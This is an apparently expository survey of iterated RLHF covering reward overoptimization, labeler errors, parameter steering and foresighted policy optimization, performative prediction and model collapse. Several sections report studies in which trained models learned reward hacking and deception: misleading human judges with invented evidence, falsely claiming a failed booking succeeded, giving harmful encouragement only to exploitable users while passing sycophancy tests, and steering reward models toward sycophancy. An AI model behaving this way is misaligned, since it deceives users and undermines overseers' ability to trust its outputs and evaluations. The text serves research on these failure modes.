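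Many exploits also vary in degree, and a universal exploit disappears from the comparisons only if every response has it to the same degree. If every answer flatters the user but some flatter more than others, people can still mark down the worst. The amount of contrast then depends on the variance of f. The expected squared difference in f between two independent responses is twice that variance, which is again 2p(1 − p) for a feature that is either present or absent.

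Pairing current responses with older ones restores the gradient, but the gradient may point the wrong way. If the current policy's answers have better content but also contain the exploit, people may prefer them 80% of the time despite the exploit. A reward model that doesn't detect the better content may then learn to reward the exploit instead. Pairs that differ in the exploit but are otherwise similar give clearer evidence of how the exploit itself affects people's preferences.

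The loop can also fail while contrast remains available. The language-model experiment in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* preserved contrast throughout by comparing every policy response with one from a frozen model. Standard iterative RLHF still did worse than a version that accounted for parameter steering, the effect of the policy's outputs on the reward model later trained on them.

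### Errors that labelers share

In the cases so far, people's preferences were right but the data failed to capture them. If people prefer the exploit, more comparisons only reinforce the reward model's error. Suppose labelers choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60% of the time. Even with unlimited data, a reward model that fits these labels scores the wrong answer 0.41 higher.

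A reward error is hard to measure when people endorse the behavior it rewards. The gold reward in RLHF is normally human judgment, so such an exploit opens no gap between the proxy and gold rewards. Detecting it requires a standard outside the labels, such as an answer key. Ziegler and colleagues suspected a mild version of this error, in which labelers treated copied sentences as a sign of accuracy.

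Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured correctness separately from approval. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. One was to answer questions about long stories and argue for the answer. The other was to write programs, which the researchers checked with an average of 34 tests each. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests instead of using a trained reward model. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program.

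Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but people approved more outputs and made more mistakes:

| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Share of judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
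| Programs, easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code and cast doubt on the size of these effects in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the reward models for the story task never received the story. The policy received only the story's opening, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The policy had no way to learn which answers were correct, so it could improve only by sounding persuasive. When they reran the original setup, the policy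 learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time.

Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model with a longer context window, and had it reason before answering. They tested this only in the setting with the general reward model, one of three, and did not repeat the human study. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance and the proxy reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness, so truncation alone does not explain the original result. Truncation was less severe in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

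According to the critique, Wen and colleagues regarded the limited information as part of a realistic evaluation setup. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strongly the experiment shows that this happens in ordinary RLHF. The original figures are therefore better evidence of what optimization can do when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones than of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading behavior. Wen and colleagues also trained each policy only once, so the experiment doesn't show what a reward model retrained on the misled evaluators' judgments would have learned.

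In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) iteratively trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each iteration, simulated users talked to the latest model and gave it a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained it directly on these ratings, without a separate reward model. In one environment, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the error, and over the iterations it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

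Harmful behavior appeared within a few iterations and became more extreme as training went on. Fresh ratings of the latest outputs did not correct it, because the ratings favored it. In simulated therapy conversations where only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's.

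The same targeting would be hard to catch with pairwise comparisons. If the policy always used an exploit with 2% of users and never with the others, no pair would be informative, because both responses in a pair would go to the same user and would either both use the exploit or both avoid it. The formula 2p(1 − p) would wrongly give 39 informative pairs in 1,000.

These results come from conversations designed to test for manipulation, with language models simulating the users. Williams and colleagues call one of their setups unrealistic and ran no experiments with real people. They also point out that paid labelers are harder to target, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and can then exploit only weaknesses that many labelers share.

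Simulations that use a gold model exclude this kind of blind spot by design. Wolf and colleagues, for instance, used the same 7-billion-parameter model to label the comparisons and to measure the gold reward. If that model scored a bad answer too highly, learning the same error would count as an improvement. Their finding that overoptimization usually shrinks therefore applies to missing and discarded comparisons, but doesn't show what happens when the labels are wrong.

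### How errors pass from one round to the next

Reward errors can carry over into later rounds through the policy's weights, the reward model's weights, retained labels or a refreshed reference policy, each of which passes on something different.

The policy's weights retain the exploit and can also retain a loss of variety, which leaves later training with fewer alternatives to reinforce. A corrected reward model may be slow to remove an exploit that has become universal. If a single logit controls the exploit's probability p, the policy gradient on that logit is w · p(1 − p), where w is the penalty. For the same w, the gradient is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Wolf and colleagues found that heavily overoptimized policies were hard to recover. If the next round starts halfway between the last round's initial and final weights, it keeps half of that round's change, and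 that half remains in every later starting point unless further training reverses it.

If a developer continues training the previous reward model, responses that the new data do not cover keep roughly the scores they had. These include exploits that have stopped producing informative pairs. Correct scores also survive, including penalties learned from comparisons that the developer has since discarded. Combining several reward models can pass on part of their errors. If the first of four overrates an exploit by 2 points and the others score it correctly, averaging their scores leaves an error of 0.5, while taking the lowest score leaves none.

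Labels retained from earlier rounds include any mistakes the labelers made. Suppose half of the responses in round 1 contain an exploit, and labelers prefer it in 60% of the 500 informative pairs. The developer then improves the instructions, and in round 2 the labelers prefer it in only 30% of informative pairs. But 90% of responses now contain the exploit, so round 2 supplies just 180 such pairs. In the combined data, 52% of the informative labels still favor the exploit. Keeping old labels avoids losing evidence but can preserve labeling errors, so whether it is safer than discarding them depends on the kind of blind spot.

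If the reference policy is updated after each round, the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from what it learned in the last round. Suppose a reward model overrates an exploit by 0.41, the penalty weight is 0.1 and each round reaches its exact optimum. One round multiplies the odds of the exploit by about 58, which raises its share from 1% to 37%. If the error remains, later rounds also end at 37% with a fixed reference, but the second round ends at 97% if the reference is updated to the latest policy.

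Refreshing the reference also slows recovery. If the third reward model underrates the exploit by the same 0.41, a policy with the refreshed reference still uses the exploit 37% of the time after that round, compared with about 0.02% for a policy with the original reference.

Updating the reference policy can nevertheless improve results when the reward model's remaining signal is good. In an ablation on summarization, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* kept the original reward model and changed only the reference policy partway through training. The share of summaries that the gold model rated above the human-written ones rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. This was a single run with a 1-billion-parameter policy, but it shows that updating the reference policy does not always make overoptimization worse.

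A developer could block all four channels by restarting both models, using only new labels and keeping the reference fixed. The same error could still arise, because both models would start from the same checkpoints as before and the labelers would probably have the same habits and instructions.

### Persisting and replacement exploits

Wolf and colleagues ask whether iterated RLHF solves overoptimization, postpones it, or starts a cycle in which it recurs "in different forms". A developer can't tell from the gap between proxy and gold reward whether an old exploit has survived or a new one has replaced it. To find out, the developer has to check whether the new reward model still overrates the old pattern and whether the policy still produces it.

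Williams and colleagues found that altering the training signal could replace one harmful behavior with another. In the booking environment, they used another language model to filter out conversations it judged harmful. The assistant then no longer learned to lie about the booking, but it learned to talk users out of making one, which the filter was worse at catching. They compared separate training runs, not successive rounds of one run, but a retrained reward model could cause a similar substitution if it penalized only the behavior in its latest data.

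The example with three answer lengths shows how a limited reward model can produce a repeating cycle. The first reward model adds 0.885 for each step up in length. With a KL penalty weight of 0.227, the policy starts with almost no long answers and ends with about 1% short, 49.5% medium and 49.5% long. The average proxy reward rises from 0.46 to 1.31, while the average true score stays at 0.495.

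If the developer now retrains the reward model on comparisons from this policy alone, people mark down the long answers and the best fit becomes w ≈ −0.885. The new model correctly scores medium answers above long ones, but it also scores short answers above medium ones, so short answers replace long ones as the exploit. If the developer also refreshes the reference policy, optimization returns the policy to exactly its original mix, and the next reward model will overrate long answers again.

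Training on both datasets together gives w = 0, which ends the cycle because neither long nor short answers earn extra reward. However, the model no longer favors medium answers either. A reward model with a separate score for each length could fit all the comparisons. With enough data, it would learn the true scores from the SFT policy's responses alone, and one round of optimization would raise the share of medium answers to about 99%.

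## How a policy influences the reward model trained on its outputs

PPO treats the reward model as fixed throughout a round, so ordinary training ignores parameter steering (the policy's influence on the reward model trained on its outputs) and its effect on the policy's scores in later rounds. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Etienne Gauthier, Francis Bach and Michael Jordan work out this missing effect and argue that it explains why a policy can keep exploiting a reward model even as the developer retrains it.

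### The policy as leader and the reward model as follower

Gauthier and colleagues treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower. The policy's parameters θ determine which responses it produces. If the reward model trains close to convergence before the policy changes again, its parameters settle at φ*(θ), the values with the lowest loss on those responses.

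The policy's objective J is the average proxy reward minus the KL penalty. It depends on θ directly, through the responses, and indirectly, through the reward model that learns from them. The chain rule separates the two effects:

total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The term ∂J/∂θ is the ordinary policy gradient, which PPO estimates. The product that follows it is the parameter-steering gradient, which measures how changing the policy would change its own future scores.

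To calculate dφ*/dθ, the researchers use influence functions, a tool from statistics. An influence function measures how far a model's fitted parameters move when one training example gets slightly more weight:

I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(x, y)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the reward model's loss on the example, and H is the Hessian of the total loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply that loss curves. An example that the reward model already fits well has a gradient near zero and hardly moves the parameters, while a badly fitted one moves them further, especially in directions where the total loss is nearly flat.

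With influence functions, the steering gradient takes the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, as if each response earned some extra reward. A policy trained on the total gradient therefore maximizes the following effective reward, minus the usual KL penalty:

effective reward = r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y)

The vector ḡ is the gradient of the reward model's score, averaged over the policy's responses. The product ḡ · I estimates how much the policy's average score would rise if this response had more weight in the reward model's training. Gauthier and colleagues derive the result for a reward model trained on numerical ratings, then extend it to comparisons between the policy's response and one from a fixed reference policy.

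### How alignment collapse is supposed to happen

The proxy reward r is the true reward U plus an error e. The ordinary policy gradient is the gradient of the average true reward plus the gradient of the average error, and the optimizer receives only their sum. It therefore shifts the policy towards both good and overrated responses.

Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. Retraining may correct the scores of responses the policy has begun to exploit, but by then the policy has moved into a region where the reward model is still uncalibrated. The next correction comes too late for the same reason.

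They also make a stronger claim, that collapse is a loop in which training the reward model on exploitative responses reinforces the errors they exploit. This account fits less well when the labels are correct, because training on an overrated response then lowers its score. Errors on other responses could still grow, because their scores depend on the same parameters. If labelers share the reward model's mistake, though, retraining does reinforce it directly.

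### Deriving a usable correction

Foresighted policy optimization (FPO) adds the missing steering term to the policy's reward, multiplied by a weight γ. The exact term requires inverting the Hessian, which is impractical for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify it. With a squared-error loss of ½(r − U)², the derivation goes as follows:

1. The gradient of the loss on a response is (r − U)∇r, where ∇r is the gradient of its score with respect to the reward model's parameters.
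2. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix reduces the influence function to −(r − U)∇r.
3. Replacing the average gradient ḡ with the response's own gradient ∇r gives the relaxed correction, −(r − U) · ‖∇r‖².

The correction is negative for an overrated response and positive for an underrated one. If a response has a score of 2, a true reward of 1 and a squared gradient norm of 4, the correction is −4. With γ = 0.05, the response's reward in policy training falls from 2 to 1.8.

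This formula requires the true reward, which a developer doesn't have, so the second version of FPO estimates the correction from changes in the reward model. One gradient step on a response, with learning rate η, changes its score by approximately −η(r − U) · ‖∇r‖², which is η times the relaxed correction. In the example, a learning rate of 0.01 would lower the score by 0.04. The "lookahead" correction is therefore the difference between the response's scores under the two latest reward-model checkpoints, with η absorbed into the weight γ.

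For comparisons, the true reward drops out and the reward model's overconfidence takes its place. Let δ be the predicted probability that people prefer the policy's response y to the reference response y′, minus the true probability. The relaxed correction becomes

−δ · ∇r(y) · (∇r(y) − ∇r(y′))

The lookahead version estimates δ from the change in the score gap between y and y′ across two checkpoints.

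The derivation assumes that the reward model has just trained on the response being scored, but in practice the lookahead correction applies to newly generated responses. It can detect an error in a new response's score only if training on other responses happens to move that score in the right direction. If the latest data do not change the scores in a blind spot, the two checkpoints give the same scores there and the correction is zero.

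### Small simulations

In the simplest test, each response is a point with 50 coordinates. Only the first three can add true reward, which peaks at 10 when each of them equals 2. The reward model is a weighted sum of all 50 coordinates, with initial weights near 1 on the first three and small random weights on the other 47. It can't represent a peak, because a weighted sum keeps rising in the direction of its weights. In each of 300 iterations, the policy takes one gradient step, and then the reward model takes one step to bring its score for the policy's response closer to the true reward.

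Under ordinary training, the policy increasingly used the 47 useless coordinates, and its true reward fell. With the relaxed correction, the policy ended close to the optimum.

The second test uses ten coordinates, and its reward model is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy takes 15 gradient steps, and five newly rated responses enter a buffer that holds the latest 50. Ordinary training moved towards the optimum and then drifted away, while training with the relaxed correction reached it. The researchers repeated the test with five random seeds.

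They then varied the reward model and its data while keeping ordinary policy training. Widening both hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated collapse. Extending the buffer from 50 to 500 responses did not consistently prevent it, but keeping every response allowed ordinary training to approach the optimum. A 500-response buffer covers only the last 100 iterations, or 2.5% of the run, while the full history grows to 20,000 responses.

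None of these runs included the steering term, yet some avoided collapse, so omitting the term is not enough to cause collapse, even in this environment. Collapse also requires a reward model that lacks either the capacity to represent the true reward or the data to learn it. A developer can address both problems without changing how the policy trains.

The successes of FPO in these simulations also need a closer look, because both use the relaxed correction with the true reward supplied. Writing c for γ‖∇r‖², the corrected reward is

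r − c(r − U) = (1 − c)r + cU

The policy trains on a mixture of the proxy and the true reward, while the baseline trains only on the proxy. In the linear test, ∇r is the response itself and γ is 0.1. At the optimum, where three coordinates equal 2, the squared norm of ∇r is 12 and c is 1.2. The corrected reward is therefore 1.2U − 0.2r, which gives the proxy a negative weight. A policy trained on this reward should be expected to find the true optimum, and the test can't show how much of the benefit comes from foresight.

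### The language-model experiment

Gauthier and colleagues also trained the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 iterations, the policy generated eight responses to one prompt. The training code picked the response with the highest reward, with or without a correction, and trained the policy to make it more likely. The reward model then learned from a comparison between this response and one from a frozen copy of Llama. The frozen copy also supplied the preference between the two.

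After training, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | First's win rate, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO vs. ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs. ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
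| Relaxed FPO vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version used the frozen model's preferences to choose among the eight responses, so it again had information the baseline lacked. The lookahead version is the fairer comparison because, like the baseline, it used those preferences only to train the reward model, but its advantage is much smaller. Nearly half of its comparisons with ordinary training were ties, and the p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, where a two-sided test would give about 0.057. These tests also treat the trained models as fixed, and every run used the same random seed, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

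The lookahead estimate had the same sign as the reward model's true overconfidence for about 93% of the candidate responses, and for over 99% of those with above-median errors. However, the researchers trained only the reward model's final layer, so each update changed the scores of all responses through the same few parameters. It is unclear whether the estimate would be as accurate if every layer were trained.

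True reward in this experiment was the average log-likelihood per token, within fixed limits, that the frozen Llama assigned to a response. The policy started from this same model, so the relaxed correction may have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty would. The training loop had no separate KL penalty. The experiment compared the trained policies only with one another, not with the original Llama, so it can't test this explanation or show whether ordinary training made the model worse, which is what collapse would mean.

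The selected answers in the paper suggest that the relaxed version may also have succeeded because it was more cautious. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the other two models correctly answered that none do, while the relaxed version declined to provide information. The judge was instructed to penalize confident falsehoods, which could favor caution. A few selected answers aren't enough to tell how often this happened.

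The setup limits what the experiment shows about full-scale RLHF. Training responses were at most 32 tokens long, and the reward model and policy each updated every four iterations, without the full retraining between rounds that the leader-follower theory assumes. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, so the corrections did not noticeably reduce general ability.

The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 checkpoints in the neural-network simulation, and it failed at every one. Without convexity, the reward model has no guaranteed unique response to the policy, so the theorem about the total gradient no longer strictly applies. Dropping the Hessian still changed the direction of the correction very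 little (average cosine similarity 0.956), which supports the simplification in that environment.

### When foresight corrects itself

Gauthier and colleagues describe a policy that follows the total gradient as naturally self-correcting, because exploiting an overrated response produces data that will lower its score. This is exactly right in the case where the reward model learns from numerical ratings by squared error, trains only on the current policy's responses and includes a freely adjustable constant. At the lowest loss, its errors on those responses must average zero, since otherwise shifting the constant would reduce the loss further. After retraining, the policy's average proxy reward therefore equals its average true reward, however poor the reward model is in other ways, so policy training that accounts for the retraining gains nothing from an exploit.

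Foresight can do harm without the constant. Suppose a reward model scores responses as w · f, where f is a single feature. Response B has f = 1 and a true reward of 1, and response A has f = −1 and a true reward of −5. If the policy produces only B, the reward model learns w = 1 and scores A at −1, so ordinary training does not push the policy toward A.

The total gradient points the other way. If the policy produces A with probability p, the best-fitting weight rises to 1 + 4p, because A's terrible rating makes the feature look more valuable. The average proxy reward becomes (1 + 4p)(1 − 2p), which is highest at p = 1/8. At that point, the proxy reward has risen from 1 to 1.125, while the true reward has fallen from 1 to 0.25. The proxy reward rises because retraining on an occasional awful response raises the scores of all the others.

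The relaxed correction avoids this failure because it counts only the effect of training on a response's own score. When the starting policy produces only B, the exact steering term adds 4 to A's reward, while the relaxed correction subtracts 4 (at γ = 1). Here the relaxed correction improves the incentive by reversing it, although it is usually described as an approximation.

Neither safeguard fully applies when the reward model is trained on comparisons. Comparisons constrain only the gaps between scores, so they can't force the average error to zero. The relaxed correction can also change sign. For example, if the gradient of the policy's response is 1 and that of the reference response is 2, the product 1 · (1 − 2) is −1, and the correction rewards an overrated response.

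Foresight also depends on accurate labels. If labelers can be fooled, their ratings replace U in the corrected reward. Suppose an exploit has a true reward of 0 and a current score of 1, but labelers would rate it 3. With c = 0.5, the correction raises its reward in policy training from 1 to 2 before the reward model has learned the labelers' mistake. The policy would therefore adopt the exploit sooner than one trained on the current scores alone.

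The paper's theorem points to this risk, since it shows that responses receive a bonus for pushing the reward model towards overestimating them. The paper describes sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model this way. The claim that foresight corrects errors therefore holds only for errors that the labels would correct.

### What myopic training prevents

A myopic learner optimizes only its immediate reward. The policy in ordinary RLHF is myopic across rounds, because it receives no reward during a round for changing the next round's reward model. It therefore isn't penalized for moving into regions where the reward model is uncalibrated, or rewarded for producing data that would make it easier to get high scores from a future reward model.

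Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied incentives of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behavior. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by learning its users' interests better or by making those interests more predictable. The researchers call an incentive hidden if the learner does not act on it, even with ample training. They warn that changing the training algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even if the performance measure stays the same.

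The researchers tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent trained only on immediate reward should therefore defect, and agents trained with a basic policy-gradient algorithm almost always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each learner still trained only on its immediate reward.

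Agents trained with Q-learning, another standard method, cooperated persistently in three of five runs even without this outer selection process. They mostly repeated their previous action, so they tended to be cooperating when they received the reward for having cooperated before.

These results are relevant to both FPO and ordinary RLHF. FPO deliberately gives the policy an incentive to influence later reward models, although the relaxed version limits this to each response's effect on its own score. Ordinary RLHF hides the incentive within a round, but developers add an outer selection process if they compare whole training runs after several rounds and keep the settings with the highest final proxy reward. This selection could favor policies that happen to produce training data that raises their later proxy reward. No experiment has shown this in iterated RLHF, and Krueger and colleagues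 used far simpler learners.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that each one's influence mostly benefits others. It greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but did not work in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more. They note that the same problem can arise in training on human feedback, where a system can improve its performance by altering people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

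### Whether repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) offers another way to analyze the loop. It studies models whose predictions change the data they later face. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model.

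In iterated RLHF, the reward model is the predictor. It is performatively stable if the developer can optimize a policy against it, collect comparisons of that policy's responses, retrain, and end up with the same reward model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε · L/m < 1

ε measures how much the data change when the model's parameters change. L limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change with the parameters or the data, and m is the minimum upward curvature of the loss. If the product is 0.5, for example, each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model. The researchers showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions doesn't hold. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model's prediction alternates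 between 1 and 0 forever.

Policy optimization can make the data extremely sensitive to small changes in the reward model. Wolf and colleagues used a KL penalty weight of 0.0001. At that weight, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and the reward model scores one of them 0.0005 higher, the exact optimal policy would produce that one 99.3% of the time. If retraining reversed the gap, its share would fall to 0.7%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the same reversal would move its share only from 50.1% to 49.9%.

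PPO doesn't reach the exact optimum. Wolf and colleagues ran it for 6,000 steps at a low learning rate, which limits how far the policy can move in response to a small change in score. The sensitivity of a real training run is therefore unknown, but it could easily be too high for the theorem to apply. The other assumptions also look doubtful. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount, so it is not strongly convex without regularization, and a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters.

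The theorem also assumes that the same reward model always leads to the same data. This is approximately true if every round restarts from the SFT policy with a fixed reference policy. If the policy continues from the previous round, its responses also depend on earlier reward models, so the same reward model can lead to different data in different rounds.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines stability in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that regularization can slow retraining and prevent large jumps, and that using results from several earlier training steps helps convergence. Keeping comparisons from earlier rounds might similarly help an RLHF loop, because new data would then make up a smaller part of each training set. *Stabilizing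 Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the earlier convergence analysis does not cover models that strongly affect their data.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) addresses those cases, including models with an arbitrarily strong influence on the outcome. It assumes that at least a small component of the outcome, such as an item's intrinsic quality, doesn't depend on the model. In RLHF, people's judgments could plausibly provide this stable signal, since changing the policy changes which responses people see but not necessarily how they judge them. However, the results apply to a particular family of retraining rules, and nobody has shown that a reward model and PPO together behave like one of them.

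A loop that doesn't meet these conditions won't necessarily cycle or diverge. Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimization usually shrank over four rounds despite their very small KL penalty. The theory doesn't guarantee that outcome, and four rounds are too few to tell whether a loop has converged.

### Stable reward models can still be poor

A stable reward model is the best fit to the data it produces, but another reward model might lead to better data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal when their effect on the data is taken into account. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close when the data are not very sensitive to the model and the loss is strongly convex, but RLHF may again not meet these conditions.

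"Optimal" in this literature means having the lowest prediction error on the resulting data, which isn't the same as being good for people. Suppose a forecaster predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the forecast changes the coin so that the true probability becomes 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 0.75, which matches the true probability. But a forecast of 0.83 has a lower expected squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), though the true probability is then only 0.77. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the forecast's inaccuracy raises it.

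A reward model could lower its error in a similar way. If people prefer one response to another 60% of the time, the lowest possible average Bradley-Terry loss is about 0.67. If they prefer it 95% of the time, the lowest possible loss is about 0.20. A reward model would therefore have an easier prediction task if it led the policy to produce one good answer and one terrible answer to each prompt, rather than two good answers.

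In Gauthier and colleagues' linear test, the loop between the policy and the reward model can settle in a poor state. They analyzed an idealized version in which the policy fully optimizes the proxy reward in every iteration. Each correction then rescales the reward model's weights without changing their direction, so the policy can only move along the line set by the initial weights. Under the conditions of their proof, the policy settles beyond the best point on that line.

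With the test's settings and initial noise of typical size, the best point on the line has a true reward of about 6.0, compared with 10 at the optimum. The loop settles where the true reward is only about 3.9. The reward model also scores the policy's response there at about 3.9, so the gap between proxy and gold reward has almost disappeared. Further ratings of that response would confirm its score but would not show that better responses exist.

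## What model-collapse results imply for reward models

Model collapse is the degradation of generative models trained repeatedly on earlier models' outputs. Most of the theory concerns loops in which a model supplies the answers that its successor learns. Iterated RLHF also feeds a model's outputs back into training, but people can judge every new response afresh. Many of the theory's predictions depend on this difference, so they may not hold for reward models.

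### How repeated sampling removes rare outputs

Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known account of model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. According to *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis on the theory, model collapse happens in stages. Early generations produce fewer rare patterns while average performance still looks stable. Later generations produce a narrower range of outputs and get more facts wrong, and in extreme cases they produce nonsense.

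Model collapse starts with sampling error. If a response has a probability of 0.2% and the next model learns from 1,000 samples, there is about a 14% chance that none of them contains it. A model that simply matched the frequencies in its data would then never produce that response, and no later generation could learn it. Chance also makes some rare responses more common, so each response's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, but variety still disappears because a response that reaches zero can't come back.

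Ott proves a version of this for a normal distribution. Each generation fits a mean and variance to samples from the previous fit. If every generation draws the same number of samples, the variance shrinks to zero with probability one. The expected variance stays constant only because a few increasingly unlikely runs have huge variance. Without old samples, the number of new ones has to grow faster than linearly across generations to prevent the collapse. If each generation instead trains on all samples so far, the variance settles above zero.

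### Replacement and accumulation

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much keeping old data matters in linear regression. Each input x is a vector of d random numbers, and its true label is x·w* plus noise with variance σ². The first model fits T labeled inputs by least squares. It then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise added, and the next model learns from those labels.

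The first model's expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is σ²d/(T − d − 1). With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, that is 0.1. After n generations the errors are

- replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n
- accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/2² + … + 1/n²)

Under replacement, each model's error is its predecessor's error plus an independent one, so after n generations the variance is n times that of the first model. Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved this case. Under accumulation, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise moves the fit by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much variance. The total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.645) times the first model's variance. After ten generations, the error in the example is 1.0 under replacement and about 0.155 under accumulation.

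Dataset size explains only part of the benefit of accumulation. If each generation trains on a newly generated dataset as large as the accumulated one would be, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 2.9 at n = 10 and has no upper limit. Accumulation also keeps the original labels, which no model produced.

Experiments with small neural networks gave mostly similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained sequences of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Loss on real stories rose when generated data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when generated data was added to it. For image models trained on faces, adding the data only slowed the decline, and the later models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. The researchers left human filtering of the generated data, as in RLHF, to future work.

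Ott strengthened the regression result by allowing new inputs in each generation, as a stable group of users would supply, and by showing that the conclusions hold for almost every individual run instead of only on average. Under replacement, the fitted weights follow a random walk. In three or more dimensions, such a walk eventually leaves every bounded region and never returns, so the error grows without limit with probability one. Under accumulation, the weights converge with probability one, but to a random point near the true weights, because the early errors never fully disappear.

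### Loops that select the outputs

A model trained repeatedly on its own outputs, without selection, loses good and bad responses alike. RLHF does select among outputs, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) adds selection to the theory. In its setup, the model generates K outputs each round, and a person picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the output's reward. The next model trains on the picked outputs. When K = 2, the person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

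The analysis assumes unlimited samples, a model that can represent any distribution, and a fixed reward with an upper limit that the first model can reach. The average of exp(r) then rises every round by at least

(K − 1)/K · variance of exp(r) / largest exp(r)

Improvement therefore depends on variance in the reward, but that variance falls to zero as the average reward converges to its maximum. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions relative to one another, and all other outputs disappear.

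When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) and rescales, so t rounds give the same policy as one exact round of RLHF with a KL penalty weight of 1/t. Selection is weaker when K is small.

Mixing in data from a fixed reference distribution, such as real data or the first model's outputs, changes the limit. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of exp(r) still ends up above its starting value. They also proved that if λ, the ratio of selected data to reference data, is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the reference stays below −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). With K = 2 and λ = 0.5, this bound is about 0.69 nats.

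To see how selection compares with plain recursion, suppose 1% of responses contain an exploit that a reward model overrates by 1 point, all else being equal. The reward model picks the better of two responses by the rule above:

| Loop | Share with the exploit after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Retraining on 1,000 unselected samples | 1% on average, with an 18% chance that it has vanished |
| Retraining on selected responses only | 34% |
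| One-third selected responses, two-thirds reference responses | 1.3% |

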